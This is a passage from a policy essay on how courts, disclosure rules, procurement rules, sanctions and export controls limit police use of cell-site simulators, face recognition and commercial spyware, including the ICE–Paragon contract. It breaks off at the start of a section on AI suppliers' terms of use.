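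When defence lawyers discovered the device anyway, prosecutors sometimes gave up evidence to protect it. In 2014 a Baltimore judge threatened to hold a detective in contempt for refusing to explain how he had located a phone, and the prosecutors withdrew the phone evidence. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that a judge in Tallahassee, Florida, had ordered police to show their device to the defence. The defendant was charged with armed robbery and faced at least four years in prison, but prosecutors offered him a deal for six months' probation rather than show the device.

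In these cases, the tool became a liability once the defence knew about it, which seems to be a success for exclusion. But the authorities were willing to lose a robbery case to keep the tool secret, presumably because they expected to use it in many others. A Baltimore detective testified in 2015 that his department had used the devices about 4,300 times since 2007. If the defence had forced prosecutors to abandon 40 cases, that would have been less than 1% of those uses.

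The first appeal court to require a warrant ruled on the case of Kerron Andrews, whom Baltimore police located in May 2014 with a newer model called Hailstorm. The police had a court order for a pen register, which records the numbers a phone dials, but they had not told the judge about the Hailstorm. They apparently hadn't told the prosecutor either, according to the digital rights group EFF. According to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, the Hailstorm led officers to a house, where a resident let them in and they arrested Andrews. They then got a search warrant and found a gun in a couch. The trial judge suppressed all the evidence from the house, because the police had known about the house only through the Hailstorm.

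Judge Leahy (2016) upheld that decision for Maryland's Court of Special Appeals in *State v. Andrews*. The court rejected the state's argument that people who turn on a phone voluntarily share their location, The Intercept (2016) reported.

A year later, Maryland's highest court, the Court of Appeals, weakened the effect of this ruling in *State of Maryland v. Robert L. Copes, Jr*, another case in which Baltimore police had used a simulator with a pen register order. The court assumed for the sake of argument that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment. But it held that the officers had acted reasonably in getting the order and using the device, so the good-faith exception applied and the evidence was not excluded.

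The good-faith exception can favour new and secret tools. If the police hide a tool well enough that no court has ruled on it, they can say they had no reason to think it unlawful. The D.C. Court of Appeals rejected this argument in *Prince Jones v. US* in 2017. A jury had convicted Jones after two incidents of sexual assault and robbery at knifepoint. The court reversed the convictions because police had used a cell-site simulator without a warrant to find him. It held that officers could not claim good faith after using a secret technology "that they had shielded from judicial oversight" (quoted in Techdirt, *DC Court Says Metro Police Need Warrants To Deploy Stingrays*).

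The government also argued that suppression would deter nothing, because the police now followed Justice Department guidance recommending warrants, but the court did not accept that either. One of the three judges dissented. A judge might understandably hesitate to reverse convictions for crimes this serious, because a court that suppresses evidence to discourage a police method gives up more when the crime is more serious.

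By then, the Justice Department had told federal agents to get a warrant in most cases, and states including Washington, California and Illinois had passed their own laws. Exclusion was only one cause of these changes, since the federal policy, issued in 2015, came before the *Andrews* appeal and after months of press reports. In Maryland, a bill that would have required police to tell judges about the device and report its use every year never got out of committee, according to the Baltimore Post-Examiner's *Tracking Your Phone*.

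The new rules did not end unlawful use. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the Secret Service and immigration investigators had not always obtained the court orders they needed. But police could now use the device openly if they first got a warrant, which is a permit for a single act, so they had less reason to hide the method.

### How police hide the origin of evidence

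An officer who has used a forbidden or secret method can protect a case by finding the same evidence again in an ordinary way, a practice called parallel construction. *U.S. directs agents to cover up program used to investigate Americans* (2013), by the Reuters journalists John Shiffman and Kristina Cooke, describes how a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration did this. The unit passed on tips from intelligence intercepts, wiretaps, informants and a large database of phone records. It told agents in writing to leave its role out of their reports, affidavits and testimony, and to use normal investigative techniques to recreate the information.

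A former agent told Reuters that the unit would direct agents to look for a certain vehicle at a certain place and time, and that the agents would then ask the state police to find a reason to stop it and search it with a drug dog. If the dog found drugs, the case appeared to begin with a traffic stop. The Supreme Court allows police to stop a driver for a real traffic offence even if they have another motive, so the stop by itself is usually lawful.

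Officials told Reuters that parallel construction was legal and protected sources. Their argument has some merit when the original tip was lawful, because a court may not need to know an informant's name. But a defendant can't challenge an unlawful tip if he doesn't know it existed. Courts admit evidence from a source independent of the unlawful one, and parallel construction makes evidence that came from the unlawful tip look as if it had an independent source.

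In *Dark Side*, Human Rights Watch (2018) used court records and interviews with lawyers and officials to look for other examples of parallel construction. It concluded that federal agencies probably used the practice often, and described traffic stops that police arranged to hide a tip. It could not measure how often, because when parallel construction succeeds, the court record contains only the substitute account of how police found the evidence. The known cases are therefore the ones in which the concealment failed.

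Some secrecy agreements for cell-site simulators came close to requiring the practice. Oklahoma Watch reported in 2016 that the FBI had told police in Oklahoma City to use the device "for lead purposes only" and to find other evidence by independent means.

An officer gains by building a second origin for evidence if the effort is smaller than the loss from exclusion that it prevents. In the example above, with a courtroom part of 60, lowering q from 80 to 10 per cent is worth 42 to him, which far outweighs the effort of a traffic stop.

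AI makes this easier, because a program can produce tips in bulk. In *probable cause*, Tim Cushing quotes a September 2026 investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and send the results to local police. The police then stop drivers they don't suspect of any specific crime. A driver who gets a ticket for a broken tail light would have no reason to ask to see the analysis of his bank records.

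### City bans on face recognition

San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, and more than a dozen American cities followed. Officers could still ask colleagues in other forces to run searches for them. The Washington Post (2024), in *These cities bar facial recognition tech. Police still found ways to access it*, found that police in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force since their city's ban in 2020. San Francisco's police had asked other agencies for at least five searches, which they said produced no matches.

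This is displacement, but there was little of it. Police in Middleburg Heights, a Cleveland suburb with about 15,000 residents and no ban, ran 1,377 face searches in 2025, according to News 5 Cleveland. The comparison is rough because The Post could count only recorded searches, and officers who know that a search is forbidden have a reason not to record it. Still, hidden searches would have to outnumber recorded ones by hundreds to one for San Francisco, a city of about 800,000 people, to match the suburb. The bans probably prevented many searches, although nobody could enforce them strictly.

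A police force can hide its use of the technology by having another force run its searches, because forces that do this don't disclose which agencies they search for. News 5 Cleveland also found that the surrounding county had run 975 searches for 158 police agencies in about six months, and officials refused to name the agencies. Cleveland's public safety director told the station that the city was not using the technology, but court records showed that one of his detectives had used it in a murder case.

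New Orleans replaced its ban with something closer to a licence. From 2022 its police could request face searches for violent crimes if they reported each one to the city council. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that officers had also been getting live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, whose software scanned passing faces and compared them with a list of wanted people. The officers had left the resulting arrests out of their reports to the council. The police chief suspended the alerts when reporters began asking about them.

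### When a match is only a lead

Most American police forces that use face recognition treat a match as a lead that officers must confirm. The software compares a picture with a database and lists the most similar faces, but the right person may not be on the list. A witness may not catch the mistake, because the software picks people who look like the suspect. Detroit, whose police had arrested several people by mistake, agreed in a 2024 settlement that they would not arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up.

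Officers have often ignored such rules. In *Arrested by AI* (2025), The Washington Post found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match with no other evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. There are at least 14 known wrongful arrests, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

Exclusion does little for these people, because the prosecution usually drops the charges before a judge can suppress evidence. They can sue instead. In September 2026 Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, sued the city of Fargo for $10 million after nearly six months in jail. *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match* (Agraz, 2026) reports that a face search had pointed to her as the thief in a series of bank thefts in North Dakota, where she says she had never been.

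In November a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a similar case to go ahead. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and the charges collapsed when he showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, and refused at this stage to give the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such suits. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, the department's policy already treated face recognition matches only as leads.

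These lawsuits may make detectives more careful about whom they arrest. They do less to discourage secret searches, because someone the software matches correctly has no wrongful arrest to sue over and may never learn about the match.

The rule that a match is only a lead protects innocent people when officers follow it, but it also gives prosecutors a reason to keep the match out of the trial and then argue that the defence does not need to know about it.

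### Recent rulings on hidden matches

The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected that argument in June 2026. Police investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City had run a face search on an Instagram photograph and found Tybear Miles. They then interviewed four people, three of whom picked him out from pictures taken before the shooting. Nobody identified him as the gunman. The prosecution called the search a mere "investigatory tool" that it would not use at trial, and argued that an informant's tip would have led the police to Miles anyway.

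In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Justice Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that the prosecution must disclose which face recognition tools the police used and how they used them. He added that in most cases this basic information is the minimum a fair trial requires. It could help Miles challenge the investigation or show that someone else was guilty, since one search had ranked him eighth of ten possible matches. The court reversed an order to hand over the software's source code, but Miles may ask for it again once he knows more about the system.

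The murder case against Qeyeon Tolbert in Cleveland shows how much can depend on disclosure. In February 2024 a street camera recorded a man shooting another in the back. Detectives later saw a man with a similar build and clothing near the same block, and sent pictures of him to a regional intelligence centre, which ran them through Clearview AI. The centre replied that Tolbert was a likely match. A detective then applied for a search warrant. He told the judge that the centre had provided "an identification", but did not mention face recognition. Officers searched Tolbert's apartment and found a pistol and clothing.

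Every Clearview report carried a warning to treat the results only as leads and not to use them in a court filing. The trial judge suppressed the evidence in January 2025. In September, in *State v. Tolbert*, Judge Calabrese (2025) reversed that order and sent the case back because the trial judge had not decided whether the detective had knowingly or recklessly misled the court, or whether the rest of the application justified the search. The trial court suppressed the evidence a second time, and the state appealed again.

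Each side has a reasonable case. The police had video of the shooting and had watched the suspect go in and out of the building where Tolbert lived. But in its April 2026 brief on the second appeal, the ACLU argues that only the supposed identification linked the suspect to a particular apartment. The prosecutors reply that the front door opens directly into that apartment, a fact the detective had left out of his application. The defence could raise this only because the prosecutor eventually disclosed the face recognition search. The ACLU's brief cites a Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 cases in 15 states, which found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about face recognition.

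In September 2024 a Minnesota judge went further and ruled on the technology itself. He found that the face recognition software and the process an analyst had used to link Gerald Archambault to a burglary did not reliably produce accurate results, and he suppressed the match. But he refused to dismiss the case, because someone had separately named Archambault as the suspect. Judges may find such rulings easier to accept when suppressing the match does not free the defendant. This also means that police lose little by running a doubtful search if they expect to have other evidence.

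### The European Union's prohibitions

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids police to use live face recognition and similar biometric identification in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. For these purposes, the ban works like a licence for each use, because a national law must allow it and a court or an independent authority must approve it. In an emergency, police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours.

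The Act does not forbid police to search recorded images, as they did in most of the American cases above. It classes this use as high-risk and requires approval within 48 hours, except for the first identification of a suspect based on objective facts. Police must also record each use in the case file, where a defence lawyer could find it. But lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027.

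The ban on emotion recognition, software that guesses people's feelings from their faces or voices, covers only workplaces and schools. A police force may not use it to monitor its own staff, but Article 5 does not stop detectives from using it on a suspect during an interview.

The Act has no general rule excluding evidence obtained in breach of it. If the authority refuses to approve an emergency use of live identification, the police must stop and delete the results. In other cases, national law determines whether a court may hear evidence from a banned search, and many European judges would weigh the breach against the seriousness of the crime.

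These prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and the fines in August 2025, but no regulator announced a fine under Article 5 in the first year. Member states can also decide whether regulators may fine public bodies. In 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and allowed police to identify participants with face recognition. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the AI Act, and the European Commission said it would examine the law. A large crowd marched in Budapest anyway, and the police later announced that they would not penalise participants. People outside the police could not easily tell whether officers had used face recognition on the crowd, and the threat of it may have kept some people at home.

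### Giving the defence something to find

Exclusion works reliably only if the defence can find out about hidden methods. Police in Maryland once hid their use of cell-site simulators from judges. A face recognition law the state passed in 2024 requires prosecutors to tell the defence when police used the technology, and which system and databases they searched. The law also bars the use of matches as evidence of guilt in criminal trials, and does not let police rely on a match alone to justify an arrest.

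A duty to disclose can fail if officials choose how to interpret it. American law requires the government to tell defendants when it plans to use evidence derived from certain intelligence surveillance. Congress expanded that surveillance in 2008, but the Justice Department read "derived" so narrowly that it notified no defendants about evidence from the new programme until 2013. It began to do so after it had assured the Supreme Court that defendants would be notified.

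Prosecutors also can't disclose what the police didn't tell them or didn't keep. The analyst in the Minnesota case kept no copy of her search results. In the *Miles* case, the New Jersey State Police had no record of any request for the searches, and public defenders told the court it was unclear where the results had come from. Software could log every search, with the officer's name, the picture and the full list of matches, and store the entry where the officer can't delete it. If the log entry and the charges had to carry the same case number, a clerk could send the entry to the defence without relying on the detective to mention it.

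Disclosure helps defendants only if their lawyers can use it. A lawyer who receives the ten faces returned by a facial recognition search can ask why the police ignored the other nine, but may need an expert to explain how often the software picks the wrong person. Disclosure also has to come early, because defendants who plead guilty before they receive the list gain nothing from it.

Federal judges have considered a new rule for AI evidence, Rule 707. The first draft, published in August 2025, would have applied the reliability standards for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Judge Furman, 2026) gives the example of an officer who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and doesn't know how it works. In May 2026 Judge Furman's committee declined to recommend the rule for the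 time being, after critics complained that "machine-generated" covered too much. The committee wrote a new draft that applies only to AI, normally requires an expert, and makes each side give notice before offering such evidence.

The committee planned to hear from technical experts on 15 October 2026, according to Lexvisio (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

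Even if judges adopt it, Rule 707 will apply only to evidence that someone offers at trial. The prosecutors in Tolbert's case told the judge they did not intend to offer the face match, so the new rule would not have required them to mention it. A rule would cover hidden searches only if it required notice whenever police used such a tool to find the defendant, whether or not the jury hears about it.

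## Procurement rules and commercial spyware

A procurement rule limits what a government body may buy and on what terms. When police buy a tool, the purchase leaves records of the spending approval, the contract and the payment. Officials can enforce the rule by checking those records, even if nobody can see the tool in use and the police never take their evidence to court.

Commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments for breaking into phones, is a hard test of such rules because targets seldom notice it or agencies admit using it. In 2023 the United States, the customer most vendors want, restricted which spyware its federal agencies could use.

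### What a purchase gives away

In 2017 Poland's justice ministry moved 25 million złoty, about €6 million, from a fund for crime victims to the country's anti-corruption bureau. The money went towards Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. State auditors objected to the transfer in 2018 because the law allowed the bureau to take money only from the state budget. They were not looking for spyware, but they found the payment three years before researchers confirmed the first Polish victims in December 2021.

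Although one officer can run a secret search, officials can rarely spend millions without involving others. They need a budget, and usually a tender or a written reason for not holding one. Accountants, auditors, losing bidders and journalists may each see part of the paperwork.

A vendor that wants future contracts also has a reason to refuse customers who are likely to abuse its spyware. Suppose a vendor could earn $10 million by selling to a government that will probably spy on journalists. It also hopes to earn $100 million from American agencies, which would stop buying if the abuse came to light. If the chance of exposure is one in five, the expected loss from the sale is $20 million, and the vendor would do better to refuse it. Researchers therefore don't need to find most abuses to influence the vendor. But if the vendor sees only a one in four chance that the agencies would stop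 buying after exposure, the expected loss falls to $5 million, and the sale becomes worth making financially.

At least one vendor seems to have reasoned this way. *States' investment in spyware continues to prove consequential for human rights* (Srivastava and Wiggins, 2023) reports that the Israeli company Paragon Solutions sought American support in 2019, before approaching any customers. According to a press report quoted in *Paragon Solutions Spyware* (Schneier, 2023), Paragon also asked for a list of allied countries to which the United States would not object. People with knowledge of the matter suggested that the list had 35 countries, most of them in the EU.

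Procurement rules don't apply to tools that an agency builds for itself. Large intelligence agencies can write their own spyware, but most police forces can't, because attacks on up-to-date phones need rare flaws that can cost millions to buy. The identity-card office's sorting software is easier to write. The finance ministry could refuse to pay for it, but if an official had an AI model write the program, the ministry would have no purchase to block.

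Secret budgets hide purchases from the public and from most auditors. An ally can also buy a tool and share the findings. Resellers also operate in secret, which the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026), a study of these brokers, calls a gap in current policy.

Even the buyer's own government can be unaware of such a deal. In November 2021, days after the US Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist, an American contractor used a false company name to buy an NSO tool that locates phones. The New York Times revealed the deal in 2023, and the White House said it had not known about it. The FBI then found that the contractor had been working for the bureau itself. It said the contractor had misled it, and ended the contract.

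### The traces that spyware leaves

Spyware enters a phone through a flaw in the phone's software. Some attacks require the target to tap a link, but "zero-click" attacks require no action. The spyware can then read messages after the phone has decrypted them. It is usually designed to erase its traces, but it may leave crash reports or unfamiliar program names in the phone's logs, and it has to send the data it collects to a server.

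Researchers can trace commercial spyware through its servers or through the phones it targets. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, scans the internet for servers that respond in ways typical of a particular vendor. It also examines the phones of people who suspect an attack, as does Amnesty International's Security Lab. In 2016 Citizen Lab had a list of web domains that it linked to NSO, but did not know how attackers used them. Then Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, showed it two text messages that promised secrets about torture. A Citizen Lab researcher told the podcast Darknet Diaries that the link in the messages led to a domain on the list.

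The target of a zero-click attack receives no suspicious message to show researchers, so researchers depend more on the companies whose software the attackers exploit. WhatsApp detected attacks on about 1,400 users in 2019 and about 90 in early 2025. Apple has warned users in more than 150 countries since 2021, though a warning does not prove that an attack succeeded or identify the attacker. In June 2025 Citizen Lab published the first forensic evidence that Paragon's spyware, Graphite, had infected the iPhones of at least two European journalists, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICE Reinstates Contract with Spyware Vendor Paragon*. A shared technical marker linked both infections to the same Paragon customer.

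Commercial spyware can take years to discover. In *Paragon's Spyware*, Deibert lists Citizen Lab's first reports on each vendor, from two companies in 2012 to NSO in 2016. Citizen Lab first reported on Paragon in 2025, six years after the company was founded. The spyware had been in use for less time than that, since Paragon first had to build a product and find customers. But The New York Times had reported in 2022 that the US Drug Enforcement Administration was using Graphite, Paragon's spyware, so the public learned of a customer about three years before it learned of any victims.

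Most targets of spyware never become known. After a change of government in Poland, the justice minister reported in 2024 that the authorities had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Outside researchers had confirmed only about one in a hundred of them. The researchers had probably found a larger share of the abuses, because some of the 578 were presumably ordinary criminal suspects, who would not have asked a human rights group to check their phones.

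Vendors also sell help with avoiding detection. 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* quotes a document in which Paragon promised that a special team would help Graphite customers in "minimizing the risk of exposure and attribution".

### What the executive order forbids

President Biden signed Executive Order 14093 on 27 March 2023. His officials said at the time that foreign users of commercial spyware were known or suspected to have targeted at least 50 American government employees abroad.

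Under the official text on GovInfo, federal agencies may not make "operational use" of commercial spyware if they find, from credible information, that using it would pose a significant security or counterintelligence risk to the US government. The ban also applies if they find, again from credible information, a significant risk that a foreign government or person will use the spyware improperly, for example against Americans or to abuse human rights.

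*Spy Games* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the warning signs that agencies have to consider. One is that foreign users have used the product against American officials or citizens, or against their own critics. Others are that the vendor has passed on data without permission, or that it is controlled by a foreign government that spies on the United States. Selling to a government that grossly violates human rights also counts against a vendor, even if the spyware played no part in the violations.

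An agency that wants to buy spyware must weigh these signs against any safeguards the vendor has. It must also notify the president's national security adviser within 45 days of the purchase. But the agency makes the decision itself, and no court or independent body has to approve it.

Crowell & Moring stress that the order is not a blanket ban. Agencies may use any product that they judge safe enough, test any product for research or defence, and seek a temporary waiver in "extraordinary circumstances". They may not have a contractor use banned spyware for them. But the order does not cover purchases by state and local police, or spyware that the government builds.

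It also covers only tools that break into a device remotely, so an agency that has seized a phone can use other products to copy its contents. In September 2026, *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech* (Neal, 2026) reported from public contract data that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had set aside $96 million over five years for these products from the Israeli company Cellebrite. ICE's previous contract with the company was worth $35.5 million.

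A conditional rule has a clear advantage over a complete ban because it gives spyware vendors a reason to turn away abusive customers. Vendors that keep those customers risk losing sales to American agencies. But neither test covers misuse by the American agency itself. Other law has to address that, mainly the Fourth Amendment and the wiretap laws, and a court can exclude hacked material only if someone tells the defence about it.

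### The Paragon contract

The order's best-known test began when ICE bought a product from Paragon's American branch for $2 million without holding a competition. The product's name did not appear in the public contract records.

| Date | What happened | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2024 | ICE signs the contract | Contract records and press reports |
| 8 October 2024 | The government stops work under it | Press reports |
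| 30 August 2025 | ICE lifts the stop order | Contract records |
| 20 January 2026 | ICE closes the contract | Contract records |
| 1 April 2026 | ICE's acting director says he has approved a spyware tool | A letter to members of Congress |
| May 2026 | The department above ICE denies any relationship with Paragon | A statement to the press |

The White House stopped the contract after eleven days to check whether it complied with the order. The campaign group Access Now notes that this was a week after the press revealed the deal. The order gave officials a reason to intervene, but they may have learned of the contract only from the press.

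The stop lasted nearly eleven months. During that time, the American investment firm AE Industrial Partners bought Paragon, reportedly for $500 million, and merged it with REDLattice, a cybersecurity company in Virginia. Donald Trump also replaced Biden as president. When ICE revived the contract, the government did not publish the result of any review, and Access Now could not establish whether the government had finished one.

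The executive order applies to vendors "foreign or domestic", as Security Magazine points out, and foreign control is only one of its warning signs. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the digital rights group EFF, called the revival an "end run around the executive order", which he described more narrowly as a ban on spyware under foreign control. On that reading, American ownership was enough to avoid the ban.

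Paragon's record had become worse on another of those signs. In January 2025, while the contract was on hold, WhatsApp revealed the attacks on about 90 of its users, including journalists and activists. An Italian parliamentary committee later confirmed that the Italian government had used Graphite on two activists who help migrants at sea. ICE could reply that the order also lets it consider a vendor's safeguards, and that Paragon says it cut off its Italian customers after they refused its help investigating an attack on a journalist. Italy denies that Paragon ended the contracts. Nobody outside the government can judge how ICE weighed any of this, because ICE has not published its reasons.

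In October 2025 three Democratic members of Congress asked about Graphite, and Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, replied on 1 April 2026. He wrote that he had approved a tool for use against drug traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations that communicate through encrypted apps. According to NPR's *ICE acknowledges it is using powerful spyware* (2026), he also wrote that he had "certified" that the tool posed no significant risk of either kind covered by the order. He did not say who could be a target, or whether agents would use the tool inside the United States.

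Lyons's letter did not name the tool, as Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) later pointed out, but NPR at first took it as a sign that ICE was using Graphite. ICE had closed the Paragon contract ten weeks before Lyons wrote. In May the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, said that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new owner. It would not say whether ICE could still get Paragon's tools through a third party, or "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026).

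Congress has had little more success. In July Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees the department, asked ICE for every notice and analysis it had produced under the order. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) published his letter, in which he complained that ICE had given no substantive answer to requests from the previous December and January. The news site 404 Media sued for the contract papers. ICE found 673 pages that might be relevant and at first released 77, most of them heavily redacted.

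ICE bought something from Paragon, its head approved some spyware tool, and the Paragon contract has ended. Outsiders could follow nearly every step of the purchase in a government database, but they have not been able to confirm any use. The public still doesn't know whether ICE ever used Graphite, which spyware it uses now, or against whom.

### Blacklists, sanctions and a lawsuit

The United States has also used measures other than procurement rules. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that makes it hard for American companies to supply a foreign firm. NSO was already deep in debt, and the credit rating agency Moody's warned that month that the company might default. According to Michigan Public, NSO has spent nearly $8 million on lobbying in the United States since 2020, and its first priority is thought to be getting off the list. This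 spending suggests that the listing has done the company significant damage.

In the same month as the listing, Apple also sued NSO, and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its firms could sell such tools from 102 to 37. It is hard to say how much each of these events contributed to NSO's decline.

Sanctions go further, because they freeze a target's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. In 2024 the Treasury imposed them on Intellexa, the group behind the spyware Predator, and on several people connected with it. The security company Recorded Future saw Predator's servers become less active after the sanctions and a series of public reports. Within months it found new servers, so some of the activity had moved rather than stopped. The new servers used an extra layer of machines that made it harder to tell which country a customer was in.

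In December 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on three senior figures linked to Intellexa. Two months later a Greek court convicted one of them over the use of Predator in Greece.

WhatsApp and its parent company, Meta, sued NSO in 2019 over the attack on the 1,400 users, and a jury awarded them about $168 million in May 2025. The judge later cut the award to about $4 million but forbade NSO to target WhatsApp again. NSO was still appealing against that order in May 2026. The order may matter more to NSO than the money, because WhatsApp is a common way into a phone for hacking products.

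This kind of lawsuit can succeed without help from the agency that used the spyware. The plaintiff was a company that could see the attack on its servers and afford six years of litigation. Few of the people whose phones NSO's customers attacked could have done both.

### Export licences, a code of practice and prosecutions

Many governments license exports of spyware. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons and related technology. In 2013 its members agreed to control exports of systems for delivering and operating "intrusion software". Each member decides for itself which sales to approve. Israel is not a member but has its own licensing system.

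The first American draft, in 2015, showed how hard it can be to distinguish attack tools from defensive ones. Security researchers objected that it might require a licence for the examples of attacks they send each other in order to fix flaws. The members added exemptions in 2017, and the American rule took effect only in 2022.

A licensing requirement makes it an offence to sell without a licence, which prosecutors can prove without showing how the buyer used the product. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of the spyware company FinFisher with selling to Turkey without a licence. But a licence can also make a harmful sale lawful. Greece admitted that it had allowed Intellexa to export to Madagascar, a country with a poor record on press freedom.

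Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to bring governments, vendors and researchers together. In April 2025, more than twenty countries, including Italy and Greece, which have both had spyware scandals, supported its code of practice for states. The code contains voluntary recommendations that governments control their own use of hacking tools, favour responsible vendors when they buy, and help victims. Victims cannot enforce it, but it may help officials who already want stricter rules.

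Prosecutions over the use of spyware are rare and slow. Polish prosecutors charged a former deputy justice minister in 2024 over the money used to buy Pegasus, so their case also relied on the purchase. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) reported in November that European victims face years of legal battles and get few answers, because governments treat surveillance as a national security matter. The Greek conviction is an exception, and it came nearly four years after the scandal broke.

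### Whether the market shrank

Based on the available figures, the spyware market as a whole does not appear to have shrunk. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024) traced 435 companies, investors and other participants in 42 countries. The Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2025) put the total at 561 in 46 countries. Some of the increase must come from a longer search, and these counts do not measure sales or victims.

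British estimates also suggest that more countries are acquiring these tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in 2023 that more than 80 countries had bought commercial hacking tools over the previous decade. In April 2026 it said about 100 had access to spyware and similar tools. The two figures measure slightly different things, so the true growth could be smaller than they suggest.

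Some firms did suffer. QuaDream, another Israeli vendor, reportedly shut down in April 2023, within weeks of the executive order and days after Citizen Lab had exposed it. FinFisher was insolvent by 2022. Paragon, which had presented itself as the ethical alternative to NSO, did much better. Paragon and REDLattice together earned $267 million in the year to June 2026, 29 per cent more than the year before, according to *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026). It is unclear how much of that came from spyware, because REDLattice had a business of its own.

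Ownership has also moved towards the United States. The Atlantic Council found 20 more American investors in its second study, for a total of 31. NSO announced in late 2025 that American investors had bought it, and a former ambassador close to President Trump became its chairman. American pressure may be partly responsible, since a vendor that needs American approval has good reason to find American owners. Those owners are easier for American courts and regulators to reach, but they have more influence in Washington than a foreign company would.

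REDLattice plans to list on Nasdaq by merging with a company already listed there. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Smalley that a listing would force REDLattice to disclose more and give shareholders some power over it, but that the listing was a bad sign for governments trying to limit the spread of spyware. The merger was still pending in October, when the listed company's shareholders gave that company until June 2027 to complete a deal, according to Equibles' *BEAG · Bold Eagle Acquisition Corp. · Documents*. Campaigners are already trying to influence the investors. In September, Access Now wrote to four pension funds about their investments in AE Industrial Partners, according to Khan and Oribhabor's *Beware of spyware* (2026).

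### How long a buyer's policy lasts

Observers disagree about how much the executive order achieved. Quintin says it was "always insufficient" to keep dangerous spyware out of government, but also "the best protection we had". Access Now thinks Paragon's record should have triggered several of the order's warnings, and wants Congress to write the order into law with a stricter test. The Paragon case supports their main complaint, that an agency can approve its own purchase and keep the reasons secret.

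Officials who want to use spyware see this flexibility as the rule's purpose. Lyons argued that traffickers use encrypted apps to hide, and wrote that ICE would follow the Constitution and consult its lawyers. Some investigations probably need such a tool. But a rule that allows lawful uses also needs someone to check that the uses are lawful, and neither Congress nor the press has been able to find out whether they are.

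Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, gives the Biden administration's measures more credit. He told NPR that American resistance to the industry had reached a "high-water mark" under Biden and was now weakening. The damage to NSO fits his view, though it began with the blacklist, more than a year before the order. The clearest effect of the order itself was the stopped contract. The order may also have contributed to Paragon's caution about its customers, though that caution began four years before the order, when Paragon could only guess what the United States would want.

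American policy changed even though nobody announced that the order had ended, and ICE still claimed to be following it in April 2026. The people in charge became less willing to find that a product posed a significant risk. In August Trump ordered the creation of a programme that would let private companies carry out hacking operations, according to *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Chertoff, 2026). A vendor that watches these decisions has less reason to believe that it will lose American business because of an abusive customer. In the earlier example, the vendor turns down the $10 million sale only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that American agencies would stop buying after a scandal.

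An executive order is also less durable than a law, because a president can revoke it at any time. In June 2026 Peters proposed a ban on the department's use of spyware against American citizens, but Republican senators unanimously voted it down, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters Demands ICE Explain Purchase and Use of Powerful Spyware*. A 2022 statute published by GovInfo requires the director of national intelligence to report to congressional committees every year on the threat from foreign commercial spyware. That requirement doesn't depend on the executive order, but Congress would not learn from a report on foreign threats whose phones ICE has entered.

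## Suppliers' terms of use and what a supplier can see

The major AI companies' terms of use forbid customers from using their products for certain purposes, such as spreading disinformation or harassing people. These terms work as private bans on use, which a company can impose without legislation and apply wherever it has customers.

A supplier's usual penalty is to cut off the service, since it can't fine or jail a customer. Suppose the identity-card office rents a hosted model that is worth €200,000 a year to it, and would gain €30,000 from the forbidden sort. If the supplier has a one in five chance of noticing the sort and would then end the contract half the time, the office's expected loss is €20,000, so it runs the sort. If the supplier would end the contract whenever it noticed, the expected loss rises to €40,000 and the office doesn't run the sort. But if the office could switch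 to a rival's model for €50,000, losing the contract would cost it only that much, so its expected loss would fall to €10,000 and it would run the sort.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

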